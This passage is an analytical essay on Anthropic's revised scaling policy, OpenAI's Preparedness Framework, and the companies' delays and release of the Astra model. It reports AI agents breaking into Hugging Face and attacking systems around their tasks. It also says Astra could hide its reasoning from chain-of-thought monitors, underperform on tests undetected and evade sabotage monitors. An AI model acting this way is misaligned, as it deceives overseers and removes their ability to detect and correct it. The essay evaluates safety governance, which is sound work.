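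- A public roadmap sets goals for safety work. Anthropic grades its own progress and describes the goals as "not hard commitments".
- Regular risk reports explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.
- A list of recommendations covers the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to follow them but commits to doing so only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors.

The policy gives both recommendations and Anthropic's own plans, and the two can differ a lot. For models that could automate AI research, the recommendation calls for a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and improve its searches for weaknesses. These are mostly activities, so Anthropic could complete the plan without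 achieving the result the recommendation describes.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which the best outcome for everyone requires several parties to act together. The public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one careful company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

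Some simple arithmetic shows what the argument needs. Suppose the careful company's models carry a risk a of catastrophe and its rivals' models a risk b. Suppose also that the careful company lowers its rivals' risk by d if it stays in the race. For small risks, the totals are roughly

risk if it pauses = b

risk if it continues = a + b − d

Continuing is safer only if d is greater than a. If a is 1% and b is 3%, the careful company has to cut its rivals' risk by more than a third to make up for its own.

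Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how this might happen through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, they tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in adopting it. But Amodei concedes that a company at the front of the field also speeds the field up. That makes d smaller and could make it negative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate".

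The recruitment story is plausible evidence that practices spread between companies. It doesn't show how much risk those practices remove, so the argument depends mainly on a guess about that amount.

### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to version 3.4 of the policy describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates a duty for Anthropic.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
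|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
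| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two duties apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses it if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is expected to, plausibly because of automation and in a way that suggests further acceleration. A model that made biological weapons much easier to build but couldn't do this kind of research would trigger neither duty.

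Put together, the duty to delay is

duty to delay = highly capable model AND inadequate safeguards AND (clear lead OR all close rivals demonstrably safe)

This leaves out the case where Anthropic has a close rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown. The original promise would have required a pause in that case, and the collective-action argument is about the same case.

Uncertainty counts against a model at the hospital, but it frees Anthropic from its duty, which begins only when the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. One competitor's failure to demonstrate strong safety is enough to end the second duty. If each of four close rivals had an independent 80% chance of being able to demonstrate it, the chance that all four could would be only 41% (0.8⁴).

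If every company adopted the second duty, two outcomes would be stable. The companies could all be safe, with each obliged to meet the standard because the others do, or they could all be unsafe, with none obliged to improve first. The duty helps preserve a high standard once the industry has reached it, but reaching it takes something else, such as a law or a company that acts alone.

Anthropic calls these commitments limited. Since April 2026 it has also said in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

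### Whether the change removed anything binding

Critics of the change can argue that it removed the only part of the policy that could have stopped a profitable launch. A company can miss a public goal, give itself a poor grade and launch anyway. It can also keep a promise to consider a pause just by holding a meeting about one.

The old promise wasn't binding either, since the policy has always been voluntary and Anthropic's board can approve a new version. The promise lasted until the company thought keeping it might hurt its interests, which is when a binding rule would have started to matter. This weakens the case for the old policy, but it doesn't strengthen the case for the new one, since the board can change that too.

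Another argument is that achievable goals change behaviour more than a promise nobody expects to keep. Anthropic intends the roadmap to force it to give difficult safety work higher priority, and it promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. The argument may well hold for routine work, but it is less convincing for the rare decision where safety and a launch conflict.

One advantage of the old promise was that an employee or journalist could point to it and ask whether the safeguards were adequate. Under version 3.4, they must first establish who is ahead in AI development and how safe every rival is, and much of that information is secret.

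### OpenAI's rule and its exception

OpenAI has kept a general rule against deployment in its *Preparedness Framework*, which rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. OpenAI must have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches High. For a Critical model, the safeguards must already be sufficient during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. That early requirement is sensible because a model with strong hacking skills can do damage from inside a laboratory.

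The word "sufficiently" is the weak point. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found the new framework better organised than the old one and stronger on the risks of internal use, but objected that the sections on safeguards mostly don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The hospital's gate would have the same flaw if it required an acceptable miss rate without specifying the 1% limit or the 95% confidence.

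The April 2025 version also added an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. The company said it would do this cautiously and openly. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception could cover even a model with "critical risk", whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

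OpenAI's exception at least starts with a public event, a rival's release. Anthropic can cite the risks posed by other companies' systems without waiting for a particular release, though it may then need its board's approval.

### Testing the marginal-risk argument

Both companies' exceptions are based on the marginal-risk argument that rivals' systems already pose most of the risk. Whether this is true depends on the kind of harm.

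The argument that releasing one more model adds little risk when others are already available works best for misuse. Suppose an attacker wants help with a cyberattack and will try every available model, and each model's safeguards have an independent 50% chance of failing against this attacker. With n models, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, and the nth model adds 0.5ⁿ to that chance.

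| Models available | Chance that the attacker gets help | Added by the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| 2 | 75% | 25 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1 |

The fifth company is right that its model makes little difference, but each of the other four can say the same about its own. Together, the five models make the attacker almost certain to succeed. Withdrawing all five would lower the attacker's chance of success by 97 percentage points, while the reductions from withdrawing each one alone add up to only about 16. The argument gets stronger as the overall risk rises, so it is a poor guide to whether that risk is acceptable.

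The same figures support Anthropic's view that companies need to act together. If one company halved the failure rate of its safeguards to 25%, the attacker's chance of success would fall by only 1.6 points, to 95.3%. If all five did so, it would fall by almost 21 points, to 76%.

Developers shouldn't use the marginal-risk argument for harm that a model causes without being asked, because an accident at one company doesn't replace an accident at another. If each of five models has a 1% chance a year of starting a serious attack on its own, the fifth raises the yearly chance of at least one such attack from 3.9% to 4.9%, nearly the full 1%. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm would have been no smaller even if a competitor's agents could have done the same.

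Even for misuse, the rival's model has to be as capable and as easy to obtain, because an attacker who can use a weak model for free still gains a great deal from a strong one. The exception should also end when the rival repairs its safeguards or withdraws its model, since that model no longer poses the risk that justified the exception. Otherwise two companies could each keep an unsafe model on sale by citing the other's.

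Anthropic defines marginal risk by reference to the risks "unavoidably" posed by other systems. That is a strong word, since a government could reduce those risks by regulating every developer. The policy partly accounts for this. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies on the marginal-risk argument, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument easier to examine but don't limit how much risk it can be used to justify.

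### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several delays, which some news reports conflated. Two concern finished models, and Johnson (2026) quotes his explanation of them in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A third concerns a model that Anthropic has not yet started to train. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this delay doesn't affect the models already on sale.

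| What Anthropic held back | Unmet criterion | What runs in the meantime | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The classifiers that detect misuse are below the company's standard for more capable models | Models already on the market | Better classifiers |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Testing, monitoring and controls were incomplete | The same model, with limited use | More tests and stronger controls |
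| Pretraining (the first main stage of training) of the next model | None named; the company wants better security and alignment | Existing models | Enough progress by January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |

The first row comes closest to the case where no option meets the safety criteria. The new models were apparently ready but the safeguards weren't, so customers kept the old models. This can be reasonable even if the old models use the same classifiers, because a dangerous request that gets through does less harm with a weaker model. If a new model made each such request four times as harmful, classifiers that miss 2% of dangerous requests would have to miss only 0.5% to keep the expected harm the same.

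In the second delay, a model that failed the safety criteria is used only within set limits. Limited internal use lets the company collect evidence while fewer employees and systems depend on the model. The pretraining delay is the least like a failed test of the three. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident or concern prompted it.

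These decisions suggest that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model without a binding promise to do so, but they are easy to reverse. In explaining the release pause, Amodei gave no score that the classifiers must reach, so the company can end the pause whenever it judges them good enough.

The cost of the delays is hard to estimate. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, which is a real expense. Yet its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. The delay may not explain the rise, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend, but investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

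Anthropic's own measures are also milder than the ones it wants governments to impose. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic will try 14 days. This is consistent with the collective-action argument that a company should do less alone than it would accept for everyone, but companies can also use that argument to excuse doing much less.

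Some critics doubt that Anthropic should be making these decisions. In September, Karpf (2026) replied to an earlier essay by Amodei with *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that applied equally to everybody would tend to protect whoever was ahead, but that suspicion has less force against a delay that only Anthropic accepts. Nolan also reports that shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

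Amodei proposes a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to what Anthropic promised in its early policy, but the law would apply to every company, and no company could revise it alone.

### What OpenAI held back before releasing Astra

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra model are better documented. A model reaches the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

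OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. The company already had other restrictions in place because of the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the break-in | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks |
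| August 7 | Paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Still had its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run but held back some smaller experiments |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its strongest cybersecurity abilities |

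On August 7, OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for caution, as the hospital's gate requires. The unmet criterion was the security of the places where Astra was running. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff handled each kind of work separately after the break-in and restarted it only when it was secure. Safety research moved to the new systems first. This is better than stopping and restarting all the company's work together, because a complete stop would also have delayed the work needed to end it.

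The new controls included isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model, tighter limits on access, and monitoring of everything Astra did with tools. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, much as an unknown result blocks a candidate under the stricter gates.

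OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a version of Astra had to pass before employees could use it, and a period of restricted use after the tests. Customers kept using earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why OpenAI released Astra

Astra was still rated Critical when OpenAI released it, 27 days after the first warning, but the company had changed its judgement of the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compare the model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

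| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited cyber requests refused despite a jailbreak | 59% | 91.5% |
| Trials in which the model tried to break into the systems around its task | 56% | 0% |
| Harmful biology requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |
| Hacking challenges solved in a test by an outside firm, Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

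The first row measures the model's own refusals, before any other safeguard. Astra complied with 8.5% of the jailbreaks. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, so refusals alone would be far from enough. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers that check conversations for danger, stricter behaviour for suspicious accounts, and bans.

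The second row comes from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Researchers gave the models very hard tasks with tempting targets nearby and switched off the cyber safeguards. Astra's perfect result is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on the number of trials. By the rule of three, 100 trials with no attempts would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

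SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, ran the biology tests in the table. With stricter safeguards, the share of harmful requests that got through fell by half, from about 34% to 17%, but the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to almost 5%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expects its safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a flagged task run through the interface for programmers stops.

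OpenAI also restricted who could use some of the model's capabilities. Ordinary users get a version that completed only 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw could be exploited. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security professionals, the model completed 92%. OpenAI initially gave advanced access only to a small group of testers. The restriction clearly changes what people can do with the model, but it relies on OpenAI's checks of who they are.

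### The case against releasing it

But OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026) also states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The monitors partly rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra has more control over that text and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

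The company responds that the conditions were artificial and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol. Both points are fair. But the monitoring is meant to help when a model behaves worse than the tests suggested, and a model that can hide its intentions makes both the tests and the monitoring less reliable.

A harmful action can also finish before the monitor intervenes, because the monitor runs alongside the model. For some requests from programmers, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the conversation, because it can't connect one request with the next.

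Delay would also have carried risk, because Sol, though less capable than Astra, was easier to jailbreak and far more likely to attack nearby systems in the test. OpenAI says its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, so the raw figures overstate the danger to customers. Still, they suggest that a longer delay would have left people using a worse-behaved model. Keeping Sol was safer if the main worry was what a skilled attacker could do with the strongest model, but Astra may have been the better choice if the main worry was an ordinary user's agent exceeding its instructions.

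### What outsiders could check

Anyone can see whether a company has put a model on sale, but the reason for a delay is much harder to confirm. A delay for safety reasons would look the same from outside as one caused by a shortage of computing power or a technical fault. Anthropic's evidence about its classifiers and OpenAI's account of which training runs it stopped both come from the companies themselves.

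Anthropic has started to give outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, what it calls "employee-like access". These evaluators could in principle check whether weak classifiers were really why it paused the release. The public will benefit only if the evaluators can report what they find, even when it embarrasses the company.

Outsiders tested more of the Astra decision. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. Irregular tested the model's hacking ability and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break into a well-protected browser. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. OpenAI classified the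 model as Critical, although it could have relied on Irregular's result to avoid its own strictest rules. This is some evidence that it applied the threshold honestly.

The final step is the least transparent. An internal advisory group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, using a report that the company published only in summary. The public knows that Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks, but not whether 85% would have been too low. The public also doesn't know what standard Anthropic's classifiers had to meet. Each company could fix this by publishing the required figures before it tests its next model. Outsiders could then tell whether a launch had met the criteria or whether the company had decided what was sufficient after seeing the results. Details that would help attackers would have to stay secret, but a minimum refusal rate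 or a minimum share of activity under monitoring probably wouldn't.
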